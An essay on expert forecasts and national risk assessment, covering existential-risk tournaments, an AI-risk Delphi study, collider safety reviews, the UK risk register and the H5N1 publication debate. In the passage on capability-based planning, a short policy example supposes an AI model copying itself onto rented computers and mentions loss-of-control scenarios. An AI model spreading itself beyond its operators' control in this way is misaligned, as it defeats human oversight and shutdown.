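The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe (roughly 800 million deaths, or a tenth of humanity) by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

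Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for support for what they already believed, since no outcome could prove them wrong for decades. In line with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

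The tournament's format may have limited how much participants persuaded each other. Participants who discussed the results online complained of slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A tournament with live discussion and fewer questions might have changed more minds.

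The choice of panel probably widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of questions also affects estimates. In an accompanying survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of small probabilities. The effect may be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the survey did not test them.

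Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers, and the institute scored 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The figures below are the average probabilities they gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
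| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

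In both groups, the typical member was no more accurate than a rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores are of little use to a government choosing between 1% and 6% as the probability of extinction. The errors on AI questions are a reason to distrust forecasts that depend on slow progress, but they do not show how often a more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

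### The 2026 study of AI risks

A more recent exercise, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered only AI. The team ran three Delphi rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They recruited the panel through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people invited directly or through recommendations, 163 completed the survey.

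The study divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each category, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Between rounds, they saw the distribution of the other experts' answers and the anonymous reasons for them.

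The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and three other risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

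These figures are startling partly because the threshold for catastrophe was low. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. One of the thresholds in RAND's assessment is ten times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for money. The 2022 tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A minister who heard "a 20% chance of catastrophe" from one panel and "0.1%" from another might not realise that the panels had defined catastrophe differently.

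The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial harm, which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm, which begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. The team had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. The different kinds of harm grouped together are also not clearly equivalent. The catastrophic level includes both a permanent authoritarian regime and a million deaths, though the team concedes that such a regime may be comparable to a far larger death toll.

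If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The panel's estimates can't simply be combined this way because the categories overlap, the outcomes are probably correlated, and nobody asked the panel for a joint estimate. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both of the top two categories.

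The panel may also have been more worried than their colleagues, since its members volunteered for a survey of AI risks and rated only the risks they work on. The reported figures are means, so a minority with very high estimates can pull them up, and the experts' probabilities of catastrophe differed sharply. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

The study discloses more about its funding than about its panel members' possible conflicts of interest. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the data or the analysis. Some panel members may work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. The team kept individual answers anonymous, which makes it easier for employees to be frank about their employers' products but prevents readers from checking whether people at AI companies gave lower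 estimates than the rest of the panel.

### When the argument is less reliable than the answer

Some scientific reports put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion or less. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is:

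P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Suppose also that if the argument is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a million to the risk. This makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

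Assuming a one in a thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Well-funded physicists with much at stake make errors too. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

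Correcting for possible errors matters only for very small probabilities. If a report gives a probability of 10%, adding one in a million for possible errors barely changes it. Errors can make a danger look larger or smaller than it is, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by much more.

The weak point is P(X|not A), because nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. If that probability were one in a billion in the example, rather than one in a thousand, the report's figure would hardly change. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to collapse. The formula alone therefore cannot give a better estimate, but it shows that a reassuring report needs a second argument for safety, ideally one that doesn't share the first one's assumptions.

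### The collider reviews

Safety reviews for particle colliders illustrate the problem. Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider might produce a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used this evidence to calculate that ten years of running the collider carried a risk below 2 in 100 million.

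Adrian Kent's objection was partly arithmetical. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that, with six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million equals 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that Brookhaven could have got permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population, although this is a standard step in risk analysis.

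The same team wrote that its result meant the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%. Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero, but he objected that the limits alone could not justify the reassurance physicists had drawn from them.

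Another team, writing for Brookhaven, first said that some of its weaker limits, including one of about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, and relied on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets do not exist. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiment based partly on the original version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

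In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues add that the strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole calculation would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

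They applied the same reasoning to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it were flawed would still have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. CERN went ahead. Its safety case had the layered structure the formula calls for. Several theories imply that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got trapped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that argument failed too, the long lives of dense stars showed that such black holes must grow too slowly to matter.

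The laboratories relied on physicists to judge the risk, including some with a stake in the experiments. Their expertise was essential for deciding whether a strangelet could exist, but it gave them no special authority on how much risk the public should bear. Kent found the plainest mistakes on this second question. He proposed that governments agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone designs an experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment join the debate. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction suggests that a panel also needs outsiders to assess the science, because the correction drew on reasoning about observers that the original reviewers had not considered.

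### Whether governments should get the numbers

Officials who ask experts for numbers can see disagreements that words would hide. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the superforecasters, observes in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He adds that eminent experts have little to gain from precision, because they can lose their standing if a number proves wrong. Officials can also check numerical forecasts for accuracy later. Nobody could have measured how far the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress if they had only called rapid progress "unlikely".

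People can come to trust a probability that has no analysis behind it. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations put the chance slightly lower. The scientific study of the danger contained no such probability. When Kent enquired in 2000, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

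A poor probability estimate can do more damage when a government uses a cutoff to decide which risks to plan for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out dangers below a set likelihood, so a poor estimate could remove a novel threat from planning altogether. The paper recommends that governments ask what they must be able to do in many different crises, which they can answer without a probability. If an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what law would let them shut the computers down.

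The approach is at an early stage, and the team has used its own judgement to rate only 13 of 65 government capabilities. It also can't remove probability entirely, because a government that cannot afford every capability has to decide which crises to spend money on, and whoever picks the scenarios has to judge which are plausible enough to include. If officials don't disclose that judgement, outsiders can't challenge it.

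Governments are better off with experts' probabilities than without them, provided that they also get the spread of answers, the definition of the event and the experts' reasons. For extinction by 2100, one group said 6%, another said 1%, and months of argument hardly changed either figure. A single average would conceal this lasting disagreement, which is the useful finding. Publishing the underlying answers is better still. Saeri and colleagues put their data online, so a reader who distrusts their use of the mean can recalculate the results with the median.

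## The UK's classified risk assessment and its public register

In its unpublished National Security Risk Assessment, the British government compares the worst emergencies the country could face. It also publishes a public version, the National Risk Register. British officials start with the restricted text and decide how much of it to publish, whereas American officials attach a secret annex to an open text.

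The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released parts of the restricted text, namely the method behind the 2019 edition and entries on disease from the 2016 and 2019 editions. These pages are marked "Official-Sensitive", a lower level of protection than "Secret" but one that still keeps a document from the public.

### How a risk gets a score

In 2019 a Cabinet Office unit called the Civil Contingencies Secretariat ran the assessment. Each risk had a "risk owner", a department or agency that gathered the evidence and proposed the scores. The health department was responsible for pandemics, for example, and the environment department for outbreaks of animal disease. Departments still own the risks, although a newer Cabinet Office body, the COBR Directorate, has led national resilience work since 2025.

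A department that wanted to add a risk had to persuade a steering group of officials from across government. To qualify, an accident or natural disaster generally had to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, there had to be credible evidence that someone had the intent and the ability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. Officials could also set a risk aside because its effects resembled those of a more likely one, or because they had too little evidence to assess it.

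These rules work better for floods than for global catastrophes. RAND's rate for supereruptions, 6.7 in 100,000 a year, would pass the likelihood test, but an asteroid 3 kilometres wide, which hits Earth about once in 10 million years, would be 100 times too rare to pass. An AI catastrophe, for which RAND gave no figure, could be excluded for lack of evidence. The assessment can therefore leave out a risk because it is poorly understood, even though it may be large.

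The restricted guidance also misstates 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. A department that used the percentage would have included risks a hundred times less likely than the rule intended. There is no sign that any department did, but any numerate reader could have corrected the error if the document had been public.

Once a risk is in the assessment, its owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of the event that is severe but plausible. This keeps officials from comparing the worst possible flood with a mild heatwave. What counts as reasonable is partly a policy choice about what to prepare for. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that planners had considered a bird flu that killed 60% of the people it infected. They judged this almost impossible to prepare for, so they used the 1918 influenza pandemic instead, which they thought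 the health service could plan for at a reasonable cost.

The owner then fills in a spreadsheet on the scenario's effects. The 2019 method covered seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, public behaviour, the economy, essential services, the environment, security and international relations. Each indicator of harm received a score from 0 to 5, and the secretariat combined the scores. Likelihood was assigned to one of five bands, and officials plotted it against the combined score on a grid.

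The impact scale stops at 5. Sam Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a 2021 submission to a House of Lords committee, that this cap understates the largest disasters. In the public version at the time, a score of 5 began at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in costs, and the upper limit of each lower band for deaths was about five times that of the band below. If the scale continued this way, an influenza pandemic that killed 750,000 people would score 9, and the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. On the actual scale, both score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

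The likelihood bands in the 2020 register gave the chance of the scenario happening within a year. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the bands now cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, but the percentages that divide them are the same. A reader who compared the two registers band by band could therefore think a risk had changed when only the period had. A pandemic, for example, is now in the 5% to 25% band, which equals roughly 1% to 6% a year if the risk is constant.

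The 2019 edition had already changed the method enough to confuse comparisons with earlier editions. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) warned that some risks, such as pandemic influenza, had moved on the grid although nobody thought their likelihood or harm had changed. It also warned that attacks tended to appear on the likelier side of the grid because of how intelligence analysts work, even though officials had less confidence in those estimates. It asked recipients to focus more on planning than on a risk's exact position.

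### Where outside experts come in

Under the 2019 method, departments could consult outside experts when they wrote the scenario and when they scored it. The secretariat "encouraged" them to work with experts, but the list of people they might ask began with their own chief scientific adviser and other parts of government, and consulting academics and companies was optional. The secretariat could question a department's scores and arrange conversations with specialists.

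Expert groups then provided a more independent check by reviewing the risks that cut across several departments. The ten groups in 2019, up from the five listed in the 2016 edition, covered subjects such as cyber attacks, economics and human behaviour. The secretariat coordinated them and drew members from government, business and universities. Only one group, on international affairs, was explicitly made up of academics.

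This arrangement gave departments a good deal of control over how they were examined. The department that writes a scenario usually has to pay for the preparations, so it has a reason to keep the scenario manageable. Or it may exaggerate a risk to win money or attention. Civil servants Hilton interviewed raised both possibilities. Companies that own power stations or water systems know them best, but they too have a stake in how much protection the government expects.

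The panels have since become more formal. In its July 2026 report on national resilience, the UK government (2026) wrote that technical and scientific experts review the risks in panels, each with an independent chair. Members come from government, industry, charities, local bodies and universities. An independent chair makes it harder for the risk owner to steer the discussion, though departments still apply the scoring method.

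### What the public could read about pandemics

The entries on disease show how the two versions differed before Covid-19. The restricted 2016 edition (Cabinet Office, 2024), which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, covered pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases separately. For influenza, it assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and up to 750,000 people would die, and it warned that much worse pandemics were possible. A more detailed assessment, also released by the inquiry (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), gave pandemic influenza the top score for impact and the second-highest for likelihood.

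Officials based their expectations for new diseases on recent outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola. They expected cases among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, but thought sustained spread in Britain unlikely. This expectation appeared in the 2017 public register as an estimate of "up to 100 fatalities".

The restricted entry also stated that officials had "low confidence" in the assessment because they had little knowledge to base it on, whereas they had high confidence in the one for influenza. A planner who saw both ratings had a reason to prepare for a wider range of new diseases. Hilton later urged the government to score the quality of the evidence for each risk. The restricted edition had included similar ratings since at least 2016.

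The 2019 assessment came with planning assumptions, which set out the greatest disruption that any of the risks might cause, for instance to hospitals or the food supply, so that one plan could cover several emergencies. Hilton pointed out that the 2020 public register also left out these shared consequences, although households and businesses could have used them to prepare.

A newspaper obtained the 2019 assessment early in the pandemic. The New Statesman (2020) reported that the assessment put deaths from even a moderate pandemic at more than 65,000 and the cost of a viral outbreak at up to £2.35 trillion. It treated a coronavirus as potentially less damaging than influenza, and it urged ministers to stockpile protective equipment and plan for contact tracing. Publishing those recommendations would not have made a pandemic worse, and it would have let doctors and journalists ask whether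 ministers had followed them.

However, the restricted and public versions contained the same mistaken expectation about new diseases, so secrecy was not the main cause of the error. Hilton cites papers and reports available by 2017 which warned that diseases other than influenza could kill millions. Anyone, including experts, could dispute the published figure of 100 deaths, but nobody in government had to reply.

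Some material is still not public. The inquiry blacked out most of the 2019 list of risks, including their titles, as irrelevant and sensitive. According to the 2026 guide, the public register omits some highly sensitive subjects, particularly on conflict. The register does list a nuclear miscalculation that involves neither Britain nor its allies, but readers cannot tell which nuclear scenarios closer to home are missing.

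### The Academy's review

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method. The academy consulted more than 130 people in government departments, other public bodies and local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area. It also collected 17 case studies, including Shell's long-term energy scenarios, and tested its ideas in workshops. It published the lessons in *Building resilience*.

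The reviewers evidently saw at least part of the restricted text, because their list of its difficulties closely follows a page of the 2019 edition. But they were asked to review the method, not individual estimates, so an engineer could have found the scoring system unsound without checking the figure for new diseases.

The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations and reports that the government adopted "many" of them for the 2021–22 cycle, without saying which. In a January 2025 statement, it described the changes more specifically. The table combines that statement with the government's later reports. A dash marks a recommendation with no specific counterpart in the academy's statement.

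| | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat risk and resilience as one system and explain the assessment's place in it | – |
| 2 | Assess long-running risks separately | Separate public analysis published in July 2025 |
| 3 | Map how risks and response plans depend on one another | – |
| 4 | Use a range of scenarios for each risk | Wider range by 2025; further work under way in 2026 |
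| 5 | Let impact and preparedness drive decisions more than likelihood | Register still plots likelihood against impact |
| 6 | Review each risk as often as it needs | Rolling updates replaced the two-year cycle |
| 7 | Explain the process and its purpose across government | – |
| 8 | Review the security classification so that more outsiders can take part | Fuller public register, but the assessment is still classified |
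| 9 | Build the capacity to spot emerging risks and review local ones | – |
| 10 | Open the whole process to outside experts | More diverse outside challenge; panels with independent chairs |
| 11 | Find better data with statistical and research bodies | Greater use of data |
| 12 | Record and evaluate changes to the method | Academy welcomed the government's willingness to evaluate them |
| 13 | Pilot a grid of impact against preparedness | Academy described a government pilot in 2025 |

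The eighth recommendation bears most directly on consultation. The academy found that restricting access to the assessment also limited who could improve it, and that security rules could cut off the people who analyse threats from those who would respond to them. Local resilience forums receive the full assessment, but a university specialist or a charity for disabled people may have to comment on a risk without seeing how officials have described it.

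The last and most radical recommendation was for officials to ask how much harm an event could do and how well prepared the country was, and to use likelihood mainly for events with a good historical record. The academy conceded that officials would still need likelihoods for natural hazards and for risks where the response cannot grow quickly. The new grid would also be harder to publish than the old one, because its most important corner would list the dangers for which the country was least ready.

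### The Lords committee and twelve civil servants

A House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning took evidence during 2021. Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a submission that drew on twelve interviews with current and former civil servants. Most of the interviews took place before the pandemic, and he and Caroline Baylon had already used them in a 2020 paper. He disclosed in the submission that he had worked for Lord Rees to get the committee set up. Twelve people are too few to represent the civil service, but they could describe habits that no published document records.

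Some of them feared that decision-makers would ignore any danger that officials could not present as concrete and imminent. Others said people had little incentive to study long-term risks. In 2019 the government had merged an assessment covering the next five years with one covering the next 20, and the combined version covered only the next two. It would leave out a technology that was harmless now but might be dangerous in six years, however bad the consequences.

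Academics told Hilton and Baylon that officials did not listen to them enough. Hilton suggested that Britain copy Norway, which consults widely, or Switzerland, which sends its national assessment to a research centre, the Paul Scherrer Institute, for an independent second opinion. The submission still ranks Britain's process above those of most other countries and credits the public register with printing estimates that critics could test.

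One such test compared two estimates for a financial crisis. The Treasury had used one that put the chance at 4.5% and the cost at 63% of national income. The worst case in the 2020 register appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging, though the two exercises may have defined a crisis differently. Hilton could find the discrepancy only because both figures were public, and a department could not easily dismiss it by citing a secret source.

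The committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. It criticised the secrecy of the process and asked the government to publish the assessment unless there was a national security reason not to. It also wanted more outside challenge and an office for preparedness under a government chief risk officer. The government replied in March 2022 that it was already changing the method and preparing a resilience strategy. It did not set up the proposed office, but later created the post of head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office.

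The committee got some of the openness it wanted. The UK government based the 2023 register directly on the classified assessment, and the 2026 guide describes its approach as "transparent by default". This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because the government decides on the exceptions and readers cannot see what they cover.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published her first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. She concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread. They had also given too little thought to how several risks might combine and to the people most likely to suffer.

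She also found that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion and had not questioned enough of what they did hear. Advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, and groupthink weakened their advice. More experts would not necessarily have helped, because a larger panel can reach the same narrow conclusion if no one asks whether the next pandemic might be something other than influenza.

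Hallett recommended a new approach to risk assessment that considers a wider range of scenarios. She also called for regular "red teams" from outside the civil service to challenge the government's assumptions, and for an independent body, set up by law, to oversee preparedness. Its legal status would mean that ministers could not quietly stop consulting it, as they could with a panel convened by the Cabinet Office.

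The government replied in January 2025, the month it published its *National Risk Register 2025*. That register was the first to draw on an assessment that officials update continually. By July 2026 the government reported that its pandemic planning covered all five routes by which a disease can spread, and that it had held the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The current register covers "disease X", an unknown germ, but still assumes that half the population falls ill, as in the old influenza scenario. The guide adds that the true share could be higher or lower.

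The results of efforts to bring in outside challenge are mixed so far. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office piloted independent panels of technical experts, who will examine the plans for the most severe crises. It also set up a function to red-team its 2026 assessment of the country's 23 emergency response capabilities, with help from the Government Office for Science. This is the first such exercise, but the government's account mentions no outsiders on the red team, and the assessment is internal. The public knows that the assessment found "systemic" problems, but not what they are.

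### Slow risks and the 2026 register

In its Resilience Action Plan (2025), issued in July, the UK government promised to keep testing how ready the country was and to help the public prepare. Alongside the plan, it published the first separate assessment of dangers that build up over years. The *Chronic risks analysis* (UK government, 2025) covers 26 of them under seven themes, including technology, biosecurity and the environment. This answered the academy's complaint that officials could not sensibly compare a slow trend with a sudden explosion.

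The separation creates a problem for risks that could be both. AI is in the chronic analysis, and in February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In reply, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and to a separate AI risk register at the technology department, the parent of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues object that this treats AI as something that worsens other emergencies, not as a possible emergency in itself.

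The register that followed on 14 July 2026 has 95 entries, including 8 linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported seven additions, among them interference in elections and other democratic processes. Three of the additions concern digital systems or data centres and one is a cyber attack on the water supply, but none is a loss of control over AI. Departments must now explain how AI and other chronic risks could worsen each sudden emergency. This requirement should cover an AI-assisted cyber attack, because cyber attacks already have an entry, but it is less likely to cover an event that no department is responsible for.

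The 2026 edition gives the public more of what only officials used to see, including the consequences that many emergencies share and the capabilities needed to respond. Other parts of government are also publishing more. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) applies techniques from the classified assessment to health threats over the next five years. The government has also published a security assessment of ecosystem collapse around the world, which used structured expert judgement.

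A further review of the method is under way, and its results will take effect from 2027. It covers whether each risk should have several scenarios, a question the academy raised when it reviewed the 2019 edition.

### Boyd and Wilson's critique

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, criticized national risk assessments more broadly in a 2023 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that governments hide or fail to justify the assumptions that determine how risks are ranked, and leave out almost all of the largest risks. The assumptions include how far ahead to look, how much to discount future harm, which scenario represents each risk and what rule turns the estimates into priorities.

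Discounting means counting a future harm as smaller than the same harm today. Economists routinely discount future money, partly because money invested now will grow. Discounting future deaths is more controversial, since a person who dies in 2050 loses no less than one who dies this year. A government that compares risks over a long period must choose a discount rate, which can be zero.

An invented example shows how these choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose storms kill an average of 100 people a year. A new technology is harmless for ten years, then has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 2.5 million people, an average of 250 deaths a year. With a discount rate of 5%, a death *t* years from now counts as 1/1.05^*t* of a death today. The totals are as follows.

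| Years considered | Discount rate | Storms | New technology | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 200 | 0 | Storms |
| 20 | None | 2,000 | 2,500 | New technology |
| 20 | 5% | 1,246 | 1,185 | Storms |
| 50 | 5% | 1,826 | 2,634 | New technology |

Everyone in this example agrees on the facts, and the ranking changes three times only because someone chose a different period or rate. If both dangers had been constant from the start, neither choice would have changed the order, so these choices matter most for growing risks, such as those from new technology. A British assessment with a two-year horizon would have ranked the technology last even if nobody had argued that it was safe.

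Boyd and Wilson then asked whether global catastrophes would belong in national risk registers even under assumptions that reduce their importance. They used substantial discount rates and counted harm only to people alive at the time, which leaves out the future generations that many philosophers regard as the main reason to prevent extinction. The risks still appeared far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest, so even a finance ministry that gave no weight to the distant future would have reason to include them. The weak point is the probabilities, which for several of these risks come from the kind of expert guesswork that RAND distrusted.

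Boyd and Wilson's remedy is to involve both experts and an informed public. They proposed a public tool that would let people change the assumptions, see how the ranking changed and tell the government what they thought. They saw this as a way to give the assumptions democratic approval before anyone used the ranking to allocate money.

They have grounds to complain about New Zealand's own practice. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet coordinates a national risk register and has kept the full version classified. The public has had only general descriptions of the main risks, which show what worries officials but not why one risk outranks another. Britain's register includes a published grid and scenarios, which give outsiders considerably more to challenge.

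Officials reasonably object that wide engagement is slow and can expose weaknesses. A risk such as a cyber attack can change before a public consultation has finished, and a detailed account of how long a city could last without power would be useful to a hostile state.

Both objections apply more strongly to publishing every scenario than to debating the assumptions. A government could ask the public every few years how far ahead to look and what discount rate to use, and update the individual risks in the meantime. The public could answer these questions without the government revealing anything about specific sites, such as power stations. Officials could also publish nearly everything about volcanoes, asteroids and natural outbreaks of disease, because these risks involve no enemy who could use the assessment. For attacks on infrastructure, independent reviewers with security clearances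 are a better substitute for public scrutiny, provided they can say openly whether the government accepted their advice.

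## The US assessment of gain-of-function research

Experiments that make viruses more dangerous are harder to discuss openly than natural outbreaks, because a published method could help someone repeat the experiments. Between 2011 and 2017, the US government consulted outside experts, first about whether two papers on such experiments should be published in full and then about whether it should fund this kind of work.

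Gain-of-function research alters an organism so that it gains a new ability or improves an existing one. Much of it is routine, such as developing influenza strains that grow well in eggs for vaccine production. The controversy concerns a small share of the work, in which scientists make a dangerous virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. They do this mainly to learn which changes in wild viruses should alarm health officials, and to test drugs and vaccines in advance.

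A laboratory worker who catches a contagious virus can carry it out of the building. In 2004, SARS infections at a Beijing laboratory led to nine cases and one death before health officials stopped the outbreak. SARS was fairly easy to contain because patients rarely infected others before they had symptoms. A virus that spread like influenza would be much harder to stop. The influenza strain that reappeared worldwide in 1977 after about twenty years closely matched samples from around 1950, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

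### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Kawaoka's version was a hybrid of two influenza viruses and killed none of the ferrets, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for the work, as its director acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012).

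The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts which first met in 2005. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Selected scientists would still get the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board in effect proposed an open text with a restricted annex, although the papers contained no state secrets.

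This plan was unworkable. Nobody had a system for choosing the scientists or stopping them from passing on the details, and freedom-of-information and export laws complicated any attempt to build one. The practical choice became full publication or none. In February 2012, the World Health Organization convened a panel, which favoured full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka took part in the meeting, and Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*) that it had allowed them to explain the benefits of their work.

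The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and hear a closed security briefing, and then reversed its earlier position. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. Fouchier had made clear that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also thought that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The six dissenters still considered the risk of misuse too high.

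One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, criticised the meeting in a letter to NIH that soon leaked. He complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got, and that they had wanted to escape an awkward situation rather than weigh risks and benefits. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP's news, so he was not a neutral observer, but the board's rules make his complaint plausible. The charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page requires an NIH employee to approve every agenda and attend every meeting, and allows that employee to adjourn any meeting in the public interest.

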